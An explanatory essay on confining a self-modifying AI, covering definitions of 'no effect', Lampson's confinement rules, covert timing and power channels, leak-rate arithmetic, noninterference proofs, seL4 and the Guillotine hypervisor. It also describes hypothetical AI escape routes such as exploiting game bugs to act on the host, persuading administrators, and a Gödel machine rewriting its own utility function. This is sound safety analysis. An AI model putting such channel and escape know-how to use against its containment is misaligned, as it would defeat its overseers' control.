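# Whether a self-modifying AI can be confined to a computer with no effect on the world

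## The question and four meanings of "no effect"

A self-modifying program can rewrite its own code or choose the program that runs after it. Some everyday software does this, such as an application that installs its own update and restarts. AI safety researchers are interested in a stronger case, in which an AI system runs for a time, writes a new, perhaps more capable version of itself, and leaves the computer to that version, which then does the same. By the tenth round, the computer may be running code that no person has read. The question is whether people can still keep such a program from affecting anything outside its computer.

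The usual proposal is confinement, in which something outside a program limits what the program can pass to anything else while it runs. The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the general problem in 1973, for ordinary programs that handle other people's data. Confinement differs from giving a program harmless goals, since a confined program might have terrible goals but no means of acting on them. The strictest form is total isolation, in which the program cannot call on anything outside itself.

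### The locked room

A hypothetical computer sits in a locked room. Its only cable supplies electricity, and it has no screen, keyboard or network connection (engineers call the lack of a network connection an air gap). At nine in the morning an engineer starts a program and leaves. Within the hour, the program writes another program to a fixed place on the disk. At ten the machine stops the first program, erases it and starts its successor, which has an hour to write a third. In the evening the engineer cuts the power. There are people in the corridor outside the room, and there is a town beyond the corridor.

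Something other than the program should do the stopping, erasing and starting. This enforcing layer consists of the processor and memory, the software that manages the hourly change, and arguably the walls and the lock. The program may replace itself any number of times, but it must never be able to replace the layer. People have to trust everything in the layer, because a flaw there can undo the confinement even if everything else works.

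Real systems have such layers too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs. Each sandbox has limited network access and a private copy of the files. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for AI agents on Linux computers, lists what its users must trust: the kernel (the core of the operating system), the sandbox's own supervisor program and the software that runs the agent. The paper treats kernel flaws and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use, as out of scope. That scope is reasonable for an engineer, but it excludes a lot.

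A channel is any way that something outside can depend on what the program does. A printer in the locked room would be a channel. The computer's fan is one too, if it spins faster when the program does more computation and people in the corridor can hear it. The fan is a covert channel because nobody installed it to carry information.

### Four meanings

Whether the room can keep the AI from affecting the world depends on what "no effect" means. People who discuss the question use at least four meanings, often without saying which.

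- No difference: everything outside the room is as it would be with the computer off.
- No dependence: nothing outside depends on which program is running.
- No detection: no feasible test outside could tell which program is running.
- No harm: running the computer neither harms nor steers anything outside.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) tries to make "no difference" precise by comparing the world with one in which the AI never starts. In its thought experiment, the signal that starts the AI travels down a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives and ¬X means that it doesn't, the AI has low impact when the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

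Taken literally the comparison is hopeless, as they say themselves. Everything anyone does or omits has some physical impact, and small differences in the arrangement of particles compound over time. The locked room draws current and warms its walls even if the program only counts to ten. So Armstrong and Levinstein retreat to a coarser description. They list a very large number of variables, millions if not billions, and for a possible world w write V(w) for the values those variables take there. One measure of impact is then

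R = max over w of | P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given ¬X) |

or in words, the largest change that starting the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Their sample variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity consumption cannot be on the list, because it would give the game away at once. The consumption of the whole county can be, provided the AI's share is lost in the noise. What survives is "no difference in anything on the list", which is weaker than the phrase suggests.

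It is also not confinement, because it depends entirely on the AI's goals. In their scheme, the AI itself subtracts R, suitably weighted, from the score it is trying to maximise. They do recommend a box, but only to keep people from knowing that the AI is running.

The choice of baseline also matters because building the confinement itself affects the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines confinement as any measure built into an AI system that keeps it from affecting the world enough to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and adds that the measure must not itself affect the world to any significant extent. The paper still counts a metal box that blocks the AI's radio emissions as confinement, even though someone has to buy and install the box. This seems right. The engineer's room cost money and took a carpenter a week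 to build, but those effects are the same whether the computer is on or off. If the baseline were a world without the room, every confined system would fail before anyone started a program.

"No dependence" compares programs with each other rather than with an idle machine. Its formal version is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each of them some output. One group of users, G, does not interfere with a second group if deleting G's commands from any possible sequence of commands never changes the output that anyone in the second group sees after the sequence. In the room, the program is G and the people in the corridor are the second group. Deleting all of the program's commands silences the program but leaves the machine on, so the machine's steady hum is the same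 in both cases and does not count as interference.

If every program looks the same from the corridor as a silent one, then all programs look the same as each other. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) makes this comparison more directly by treating the program as part of the machine's input, so its version of the definition applies to runs of different programs.

The condition is strict, but it covers only what the model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that one mathematical function captures everything the system shows its users. They note that people can presumably get information in other ways, but leave those ways out. In the 2015 definition, observers cannot tell a program that has finished from one that has crashed or is looping forever, though a person in the corridor might well notice the difference. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) makes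 the general point that there are many noninterference conditions, depending on how finely you assume the observer can discriminate.

"No detection" means that an observer limited to feasible tests would find no effect. Cryptographers call two things indistinguishable if no efficient procedure can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Paul Christiano uses this standard in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* when he argues that an AI running in encrypted form, well away from the key, would have "no computationally detectable effect" on the rest of the world. The encrypted data do differ from one program to another, so a being with unlimited time could work out which program was running, but nobody with a real computer could.

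Armstrong's blog post *Reduced impact AI* describes a looser kind of undetectability, in which an examiner tries to tell whether an AI ran at all, not which one. In a setting close to the locked room, an AI works in a closed room for an hour, after which someone overwrites its mind and shakes the room vigorously. The AI's impact counts as small if a far more intelligent examiner, looking at the world fifty years later, could find no evidence that it had ever existed. A reader objected that the AI might run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. The reply was that it would also have to catch up with the light that had already left the Earth. This is a fair answer as far as physics goes, but a world with no trace of the AI at one date may still have been a bad world before then.

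Most people who ask whether an AI in a box is safe probably have "no harm" in mind. Armstrong and Levinstein say their real interest is "no important impact", and they use an example to show how hard this is to define. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but they would not count it as high impact, because any number of trivial things could have swung an election that close. They count changes that someone could have predicted in advance from the fact that the AI was on. By that standard, a storm that traces back through chaotic weather to the warmth of the locked room does not count as the program's impact unless the program could foresee it.

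Barrett and Baum use a different threshold. Their definition refers to a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. That suits a paper on global catastrophe, but a program that escaped and emptied every bank account in a town would fall below the threshold. An engineer can hope to establish "no dependence" from a model of the machine, but "no harm" has no neutral threshold, because it also requires a view about which harms matter and how large they must be to count.

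### The same room, judged four ways

A computer can easily have no effect in one of these senses but have an effect in another. We assume in each of these cases that nothing leaves the room except what the first column mentions.

| What happens | No difference | No dependence | No detection | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer draws the same power whatever it runs | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
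| People outside can read the computer's memory, but only in encrypted form | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The fan grows louder when the program works harder, and people in the corridor ignore it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The computer overheats whatever it runs, and the building burns down | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The fire is a slightly silly case, but there is a serious one like it. *Reduced impact AI* points out that an AI can have a massive effect just by existing and answering one question correctly, because people will rush to build more of them. It might have an effect even without answering anything. Suppose the town council hears about the locked room, is impressed, and closes a library to pay for ten more. It would have done so whichever program was inside. The town has changed although nothing leaked, and no improvement to the enforcing layer would have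 prevented that.

### Why anyone would want such a room

People who propose confinement for advanced AI mostly want to test a system before they trust it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that developers learn what a system can do by running it, and that running a very capable system may itself be dangerous. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks.) They give the example of an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them execute their own code. An AI that cares only about the score has no reason to treat such a bug as cheating, or to stay within the game if it can get more points by acting on the computer that runs it.

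Babcock and colleagues want a container for such tests to close unintended channels, stop the AI from tampering with the records of its own behaviour, and let developers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the other two. The last is easy to overlook in the locked room. If some successor could alter the computer's firmware, the low-level code built into its hardware, traces of one test would remain when the next began.

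*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same researchers, calls containment "not a long-term solution". It describes containment as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value or helping their makers find and fix their faults. A system with both properties would not need a container, but the researchers doubt that developers will build one on the first try. Containment is for the attempts before they succeed. The researchers also recommend monitoring and controlling the ability to self-modify in particular, since each improvement may help a system find the next.

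A useful kind of "no effect" must also allow for testing. If nothing outside the locked room depended on which program was running, the engineer could come back in the evening and learn nothing, since a safe program and a dangerous one would leave the corridor in the same state. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of a "leakproof" system, from which no information escapes, has the same problem, because a test result needs a channel out of the system. *Reduced impact AI* therefore allows one output channel through which the AI may affect the future and rules out every other route. For the locked room, that might mean a single printed page at the end of the day, with "no dependence" as the standard for everything else. The page itself has to be judged by whether it does harm, by someone who has already read it.

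## How a computer can confine any program

Computer scientists were working on the "no dependence" standard decades before there was an AI worth confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) starts with a customer who gives private data to a program owned by someone else, which Lampson called a service. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer can use them as evidence to ask for compensation. But if it works correctly and also sends the data to its owner, the customer will probably never find out.

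Lampson wanted "to confine an arbitrary program", by which he meant that no program could leak information while confined. Some programs that normally work will fail under confinement, and the machine may well trap a program that tries to escape. Nobody has to read or understand the program first, or trust whoever wrote it, so this approach suits a self-modifying AI whose current code no person has read.

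The promise can cover every program because confinement is something people do to a program. Lampson wrote that being confined "is not an intrinsic property of a program". The same file can be confined on one computer and free on another. Because an AI's code and goals don't show whether it is confined, an inspector should examine the layer that enforces confinement. That layer is also easier to inspect because it stays the same while the AI modifies itself.

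### Lampson's channels and rules

Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels behind them into three classes. Storage channels are anything the operating system keeps, such as files, that the confined program can alter and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which might vary with the customer's data. Standardizing the bill's format cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more work. The third class is covert channels, like the fan in the locked room. In Lampson's example, a program that uses the machine heavily slows down the other programs on it, and they can detect the slowdown.

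Noise does not close a covert channel. Lampson points out that if a program has any effect on the system's performance, however small, it can use codes from information theory to send a message reliably, though this may take a very long time.

His first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next. Otherwise it could save the customer's data and hand them over when its owner next called. A self-modifying program can still leave information for its successor within a single call, because the rule is meant to protect one caller from the next. Nobody calls the program in the locked room between morning and evening, so the day can count as one call, and the engineer needs to clear the memory only before someone else uses the machine.

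The next rule is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." A call is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. This rule is enough to confine a memoryless program, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical". Ordinary programs constantly request services from the operating system, and he found that even innocuous-looking requests can leak information. Banning explicit requests would not be enough, because the operating system also intervenes when a program reads from a disk, needs memory that is not at hand, or takes turns on the processor with other programs, and those interventions can affect what other programs observe.

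On a shared computer in 1973, total isolation ruled out nearly everything a customer might want a service to do. It makes more sense for the locked room, because a program with a fixed block of memory, its own processor and no devices needs little from outside. Even the hourly change of program can be compatible with total isolation if a clock triggers it. However, the program is limited to tasks it can do without outside help.

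Lampson's solution was to let a confined program call other programs as long as they are confined too, a rule he called transitivity. The chain ends at the operating system's supervisor, which runs everyone's programs and cannot itself be confined. The customer has to trust it neither to leak nor to help a confined program leak. A trustworthy supervisor must then block every channel, so its designers must first list them all. Lampson thought the list would be "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that it could be completed rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. This is the weakest step in the note. He offers the rest as a plausibility argument, which assumes that his own examples include every kind of channel.

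Lampson proposed masking for the legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the program puts into them. Customers therefore write their own bills, which Lampson compared to sending a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. The last rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor to make sure the program does what the caller specified. The supervisor might slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to keep the machine's apparent load constant. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward but possibly inefficient.

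In the locked room, the engineer could mask the printer by deciding in advance that it will print one page of forty lines at six o'clock. The time and length of the printout would then carry no information, but the words still would. Lampson wanted to protect a program's caller by stopping the program from passing information to anyone else. In the locked room, the caller is the engineer, who may need protection from what the program prints. Lampson's rules can keep the output from everyone else, but they were never meant to make it safe for the caller.

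### Noninterference as a formula

Lampson's rules tell a designer what to build. Noninterference, the condition that Goguen and Meseguer defined nine years later, gives the designer something to prove. Goguen and Meseguer model the system as a machine with a set of users U, a set of commands C, a set of possible states and a fixed starting state. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command. A second function gives what each user sees in each state. In slightly simplified notation, their deletion test is

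G :| G′ if and only if view(u, w) = view(u, p_G(w)), for every u in G′ and every w in (U × C)*

The symbols mean the following.

- G is the group that must have no influence (the confined program).
- G′ is the group that must not notice anything (the people in the corridor).
- The sign :| means "does not interfere with".
- w is a finite sequence of steps, each of which pairs a user with a command that the user issues. (U × C)* is the set of all such sequences.
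- view(u, w) is what user u sees after the machine has started from its fixed state and carried out w.
- p_G(w) is what remains of w after someone deletes every step taken by a member of G.

Written this way, the condition gives a short proof that all programs look alike from the corridor. Suppose the engineer loads program A on Monday and program B on Tuesday, and the people outside do the same things on both days. Call the two full sequences of steps a and b. They differ only in what the programs did, so deleting the programs' steps leaves the same sequence both times, and p_G(a) = p_G(b). Then for anyone in the corridor

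view(u, a) = view(u, p_G(a)) = view(u, p_G(b)) = view(u, b)

The first and last equalities are the noninterference condition. The derivation uses no fact about what either program computes, so it holds even if A counts to ten and B is the hundredth version of a very capable AI. Greater intelligence therefore gives B no advantage within the model.

The formula represents a program only through the commands it issues. McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that models of this kind must count programs as explicit input to the system if they are to treat causes properly. That fits the question about the locked room, where the choice of program must not be detectable from outside.

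A group can receive information from others without interfering with them. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it does not interfere with anyone else, and "isolated" if no information flows in or out. The engineer could load an encyclopaedia into the locked room, or even add a one-way news feed, and the program would still be invisible to the corridor if nothing outside depended on how it used them. Their notation also allows an exception for a chosen channel. If A is now the set of printing commands, the engineer can require that the program's commands outside A do not interfere with the corridor, which is the arrangement with the single page.

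Nobody can check an infinite set of sequences one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer suggest a proof by induction over the commands, which requires showing that no single step can make a hidden difference visible to the people outside. This makes the task finite, so a person can do it with a proof assistant, though not easily.

However, the formula represents the order of the steps but not how long they take. If the program made someone in the corridor wait ten seconds longer for the same answer, the view would be unchanged and the condition would still hold. A designer who cares about the delay has to include time in the model.

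### The price of time, and counting bits

Steven Lipner, commenting on Lampson's note in 1975, thought time was the hard part of confinement. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, summarise his view that operating systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Closing covert channels, however, seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University, 2007). One remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, so that it could not tell how busy the others were. But the people using the programs also have a sense of time from outside the system. Lipner suspected that closing covert channels might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

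Even storage channels, the easier kind, could be tricky. Lipner had suggested that one of two existing rules could solve the problem for them. Under one of these, the "high water mark" rule, a new file takes the highest secrecy label of anything its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) replied within the year, in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, that this rule can itself introduce a new channel, because the label depends on what the program has read.

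Most of Lipner's penalty comes from sharing. A computer that runs one program for one customer has no other programs that could detect when it is busy. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, drew this conclusion for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy. Using separate, unconnected hardware for each level rules out covert channels by construction, but it is inconvenient because people have to carry data between the systems. They preferred connected systems in which each processor handles a single level and only devices such as disk drives and network units handle several. The locked room uses unconnected hardware, and the inconvenience may be acceptable for an AI that needs no live data. Information could still leak through the timing of outputs and through physical traces such as power use and heat.

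Where a channel has to stay open, Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit its capacity. A channel that carries at most c bits a second can leak at most c × t bits in t seconds. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a channel limited to 0.01 bit a second leaks at most 25,920 bits in that time, which is 3,240 bytes, or roughly 500 words of plain English text. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming that the program makes full use of the channel and that someone outside is reading it.

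| Limit, bits a second | Most that can leak in 30 days | Time for one yes-or-no answer | Time for a 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,592,000 bits | 1 second | about 4 minutes |
| 0.1 | 259,200 bits | 10 seconds | about 43 minutes |
| 0.01 | 25,920 bits | 100 seconds | about 7 hours |
| 0.000001 | 2.6 bits | almost 12 days | about 8 years |

The first two rates come from the US Defense Department's old security criteria, known as the Orange Book. As Proctor and Neumann describe them, designers of systems in one of the stricter classes had to avoid covert storage channels faster than 1 bit a second, and the system had to be able to log the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits a second. The Orange Book considered leaks below 1 bit a second "acceptable in most application environments". Proctor and Neumann disagreed, finding it hard to believe that many security officers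 care how quickly a secret gets out instead of whether it does. They thought slow leaks were tolerable mainly where the secrets expire before they can leak or have a price.

They also worked through the effect of noise. In one example, a channel delivers a thousandth of a bit a second and each bit has a one-in-four chance of arriving wrong. A spy with a yes-or-no question gets a first answer in about seventeen minutes. By asking repeatedly and believing the commoner answer, the spy can be 99% sure in around five hours. Information theory gives the long-run limit. A bit that arrives wrong with probability q carries at most

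1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information, which for q = 0.25 is about 0.19. In thirty days this channel delivers 2,592 noisy bits and therefore at most about 490 useful ones. Adding noise slowed the leak by a factor of five.

Limiting how fast a computer can leak information protects much better against the escape of a large model than against a short message. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, copying them through a channel of 0.01 bit a second would take about 20 million years, which rules out escape by that route. But one bit is enough to answer a question about a planned merger, and the 3,240 bytes that the same channel can carry in 30 days are enough for a persuasive letter or a small program. The engineer also has to add up all the channels, since ten leaks of 0.01 bit a second together carry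 0.1 bit a second. That total leaves out any channel that nobody has noticed.

### A kernel with a proof

Lampson argued only that a trustworthy supervisor was possible. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in Sydney presented, in *seL4*, a machine-checked proof that a real one, the seL4 microkernel, controls information flow. A microkernel is an operating-system core reduced to essentials such as managing memory, passing messages and scheduling the processor. This one had 8,830 lines of C code. It divides a computer into partitions, and the person who sets it up specifies which partitions may send information to which others. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no other flow takes place through the channels their model covers.

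In their threat model, Murray and colleagues assume that once the system is running, all the software outside the kernel is malicious and works together. The attackers know the code and configuration of the whole system, including the kernel, and lack only the private contents of other partitions. They may run any instructions and attempt any kernel call. An AI in a partition is one such program, so the 2013 theorem covers it however clever it is.

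Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage, a property related to noninterference. It concerns a partition P and two possible states of the machine that match in the contents of P, of the scheduler, and of every partition that may send information to P, directly or through others, over the next n steps. The states may differ anywhere else. If the machine runs for n steps from each state, P must end up the same in both cases. They did not use the deletion test because seL4, as they configured it, gives partitions their turns on a fixed timetable. The number of turns each partition has had is public, so deleting one partition's turns would change that number even if the partition had leaked no information.

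The proof concerns an abstract specification of the kernel, which is a more manageable description of what the kernel should do. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, showed that the C code does only what the specification allows, so the new result also applies to the code. The information-flow work took about 51 person-months. Nearly half of that time went into making the specification more definite, because wherever it left a visible choice open, the real code might have made that choice depend on secret data.

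Along the way, the group found several potential channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved how the kernel deletes objects, and another how it delivers interrupts, which devices use to signal that they need attention. The group closed most of the channels by restricting how people set up the system. The proof partly answers Lampson's doubt about listing every channel. Within the model, the designers no longer need a complete list, because a channel they have overlooked makes a step in the proof fail.

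Lampson's problem remains outside the model. Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume that the computer has a single processor and is physically secure, that devices cannot read or write memory directly, and that only the timer can interrupt. The proof does not cover timing channels, including those through shared caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). The group thought that nobody could fully exclude timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best option was to reduce their bandwidth to suit the risk, which is in effect one of the rows in the table above.

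Later work has extended the proofs without removing the limit. For some versions of the kernel, the proofs now cover the binary code that the processor runs. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, which was the last of the security proofs for that design, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a proof of correctness on RISC-V processors for a version that supports mixed-criticality systems. Versions for multiple processor cores remained unverified.

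The record of faults in seL4 also shows that problems in an enforcing layer built on it should be expected mainly in the parts that the proofs leave out. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof of that property was finished in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code or assumption outside the proofs, including the start-up code and the assumptions about the hardware and compiler. A later release in 2026 concentrated on unverified versions and on code outside the proofs, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting a number of the issues.

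seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information could leak. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof's conclusion holds only for channels visible in the model.

The Trustworthy Systems group at the University of New South Wales is trying to bring timing into the model. Sison (2026) explains in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that operating systems typically protect memory, but using memory changes the state of the underlying hardware, such as the cache, so the next program may run faster or slower. Time protection is a set of mechanisms to prevent this. Roughly, the kernel divides what hardware it can between partitions and wipes the rest when it switches from one partition to another. The group's project page, *Time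 Protection*, describes a plan to specify precisely what the hardware must guarantee, and then to verify time protection without reasoning about time explicitly. A thesis by Liang addresses one part of this work, which is to show that the kernel's C code touches only addresses inside the right partition.

The work was still unfinished in September 2026. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) presents ways for one partition to notify another without opening a timing channel in the reverse direction, and describes the steps still needed to verify them. Lipner's problem therefore has a promising engineering solution for shared computers, but no complete proof.

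### Hardware built to hold an AI

The system that Murray and colleagues verified is also a poor fit for a modern AI model. Large models do most of their computing on graphics processors, which normally read and write memory directly, and they use many processors at once. The 2013 theorem doesn't cover direct memory access or the use of multiple processors.

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor with hardware designed to confine an AI. A hypervisor is a layer of software and hardware that runs other systems inside it and controls what they can reach. The main principle is that the AI and the supervising software share as little as possible. They run on separate processor cores, and the AI's cores have no wires to the supervisor's memory. The supervisor can pause the AI, inspect it and clear its cores, and it handles every request the AI makes to a device.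 Mickens and colleagues want the supervising software formally verified, with seL4 as a precedent. The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how well the design would work or what it would cost.

In this design, the hardware would also stop the AI from creating new executable code while it runs, or from altering its existing code. Taken literally, this means the program in the locked room could not start its own successor, but the engineer could still have the supervisor install each new version.

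If the other barriers failed, operators could cut the cables or, as a last resort, destroy the machine. Five of the seven administrators would have to agree to loosen the restrictions, while three could tighten them. Requiring more votes to loosen them is sensible, particularly if the AI might try to persuade some of the administrators.

In normal operation, Guillotine still lets the AI exchange data with the outside world through monitored connections, and it relies on a detector to notice when the AI misbehaves. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and count it among the components that people must trust. People had to trust Lampson's supervisor with a different task, keeping information from crossing a boundary. Mathematicians can define that property and have proved it for seL4's modelled channels. The detector has to recognise bad behaviour in data that the AI is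 allowed to send. Mickens and colleagues don't define "bad behaviour", so nobody can prove that the detector recognises it.

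## What changes when the program replaces itself

Lampson's rules and the seL4 proof apply to any program, and they also apply to a chain of programs in which each one writes the next, as long as the enforcing layer stays the same throughout. Other ways of making a self-modifying AI safe, such as giving it harmless goals or reading its code, have to work again each time the AI replaces itself.

### Run, then replace

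Suppose p(t) is the program that runs in turn t, and d(t) is the data in memory when it starts. The enforcing layer runs p(t) for a fixed number of steps, stops it, and looks in a fixed place for the next program. If it finds no valid program there, it starts a default one. In symbols,

(p(t+1), d(t+1)) = R(p(t), d(t))

where R stands for everything the layer does during a turn. In the locked room a turn lasts an hour, and the engineer chooses p(1). The programs and the data may change completely, but R stays the same.

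A published version of this model comes from Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They wanted to define intelligence for an agent (a program that receives observations and chooses actions) that is itself part of the world it acts on. They call the agent's current program its policy, and write

π_t(⟨a_t, π_{t+1}⟩ | o_{t−1})

for the probability that the policy π_t, given the latest observation o_{t−1}, outputs the action a_t together with the next policy π_{t+1}. The policy must finish within a set number of steps and a set amount of memory, or default values replace its output. The locked room is the special case with no observations and no actions, where the next policy is the only output.

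Orseau and Ring then take away the agent's protection in two stages. In the first, the policy only proposes a successor. The environment can read and write the agent's memory, and it determines which policy runs next. In the second, the environment also does the agent's computing, so there is no separate computer. The model then consists only of a probability ρ(π_t | π_1, …, π_{t−1}) that the world turns a given history of policies into a particular next one.

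Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells and scores a point for each step in which one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other patterns may fly in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them and may drift away from its original square as it does. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

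Any real computer, including the one in the locked room, is part of the world in this sense. The engineer wants the first model, with a fixed R, but has to build it from the same physical material as everything else. Saying that the room confines the program is a claim about ρ, namely that in this part of the world the boundary stays where the engineer put it.

People discussing self-modifying AI online in 2010 considered a design that resembles confinement only for the first turn. The AI observes nothing and makes a single decision, which is what program should run next. Its designers only have to protect the hardware while it makes that decision. The AI is then responsible for coping with physics, guarding the hardware and managing further self-modification. From the second turn on, the successor can affect the world, and people's safety depends on how well the first program chose it.

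### One layer for every program

The argument that a self-modifying program can be confined is a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Here the claim is that at the start of turn t, the layer is intact and nothing outside has depended on any earlier program.

The layer is intact at the start of turn 1, because the engineer has just installed it and no program has run. Now suppose it is intact at the start of turn t. By assumption, an intact layer confines every program, whatever is in memory when the program starts, and no program can alter the layer. Since p(t) is a program, nothing outside depends on it during turn t, and the layer is still intact when the turn ends. So the layer is intact at the start of turn t + 1, and therefore at the start of every turn.

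As with noninterference, it makes no difference what p(t) computes. Self-replacement adds little to what ordinary programs can do. An ordinary program can contain an interpreter, a routine that reads instructions from memory and carries them out, and can then write itself new instructions. For the layer, a day of successors is equivalent to one long program whose behavior changes. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 condition covers sequences of commands of any length, so it implicitly covers such chains of successors.

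For the same reason, a ban on new executable code, like the one in Guillotine, achieves less than it might seem to. Most of what a large AI model can do depends on its parameters, which the processor treats as data, so the same code with different parameters can be a very different AI.

The induction also means that the engineer takes the risk of error only once for the whole chain of programs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proof of the layer, or an assumption behind it, is wrong in a way that matters. Then there is a 99% chance that the layer is sound, in which case it confines the millionth program as well as the first.

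### Safety that each program has to pass on

Things are different if the engineer relies on a property S that is supposed to make the first program safe, such as having harmless goals. Inspecting p(1) may show that it has S. To conclude anything about the program running in the afternoon, the engineer also needs to know that whenever p(t) has S, so does p(t+1). Harmless goals don't guarantee this, because a program that has them may still make a mistake when it writes its successor.

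The person who described the one-decision AI in 2010 saw this problem too. If the AI builds a successor slightly worse than it should be, and the successor then does something slightly stupid, the errors may add up to a catastrophe by the trillionth step.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each replacement has a chance ε of losing S, the replacements are independent, and a chain that has lost S never regains it. The chance that S survives n replacements is

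(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

For ε equal to one in a million, this gives the following figures.

| Replacements | Time at one an hour | Time at one a second | Chance that S survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 17 minutes | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 11 years | 28 hours | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 12 days | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,141 years | 4 months | 0.005% |

A one-in-a-million error rate is poor for software that replaces itself every second, though it would be excellent for most engineering and good enough for any engineer's lifetime in the locked room, where changes are hourly. To keep the total risk over a million replacements to 1%, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. The same formula describes gradual decline if it is used to measure quality. If every successor is 99.9999% as good as its predecessor, the millionth is 37% as good as the first.

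The assumption of independence is doubtful because each program inherits its predecessor's blind spots. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself* (engineering87, 2026) argues that errors in AI systems that build their successors compound in structured and predictable ways. If so, the formula could overstate or understate the risk, since a single shared flaw might ruin the first replacement or none of them. Even without independence, the total risk is at most n × ε, so for a thousand replacements it is at most one in a thousand. For a million replacements, that limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains the risk.

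The error rate may also change. If the chance of losing S started at one in a million and halved with each replacement, the total chance of loss would never exceed two in a million, however long the chain. With independent replacements, S has a chance of lasting forever only if the chances of loss at each step add up to a finite total. A constant error rate, however small, doesn't meet this condition. An AI that improves its checking along with everything else might meet it, but the engineer would need some reason to believe that it does.

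Another participant in the 2010 discussion suggested using proofs, arguing that if the first program could prove that its successor had the right property, and physics worked as expected, a trillion steps would be as safe as one. The reply was that a chain of programs might perfectly preserve the wrong property. For example, the programs might work only on keeping their good intentions provable and never act on them.

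### Proving that the next program is safe

The best-known design of this kind, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with two main components, one that deals with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial software and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going by the machine's standards. The machine looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds both, it runs the new program, which may overwrite everything else, including the proof searcher.

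According to Schmidhuber, the expected utility of a self-change covers everything that happens afterwards, including later self-changes. A proof that the first change is worthwhile therefore already accounts for the possibility that it leads to a destructive second one.

The proofs ensure that each rewrite serves the utility function, which may have little to do with anyone's safety. Schmidhuber points out that the machine might replace even its utility function, if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine might delete most of its own software. It might also spend ten years of a hundred-year lifetime building itself faster hardware. An engineer who wanted "no harm" from such a machine would have to write every relevant harm into the initial utility function.

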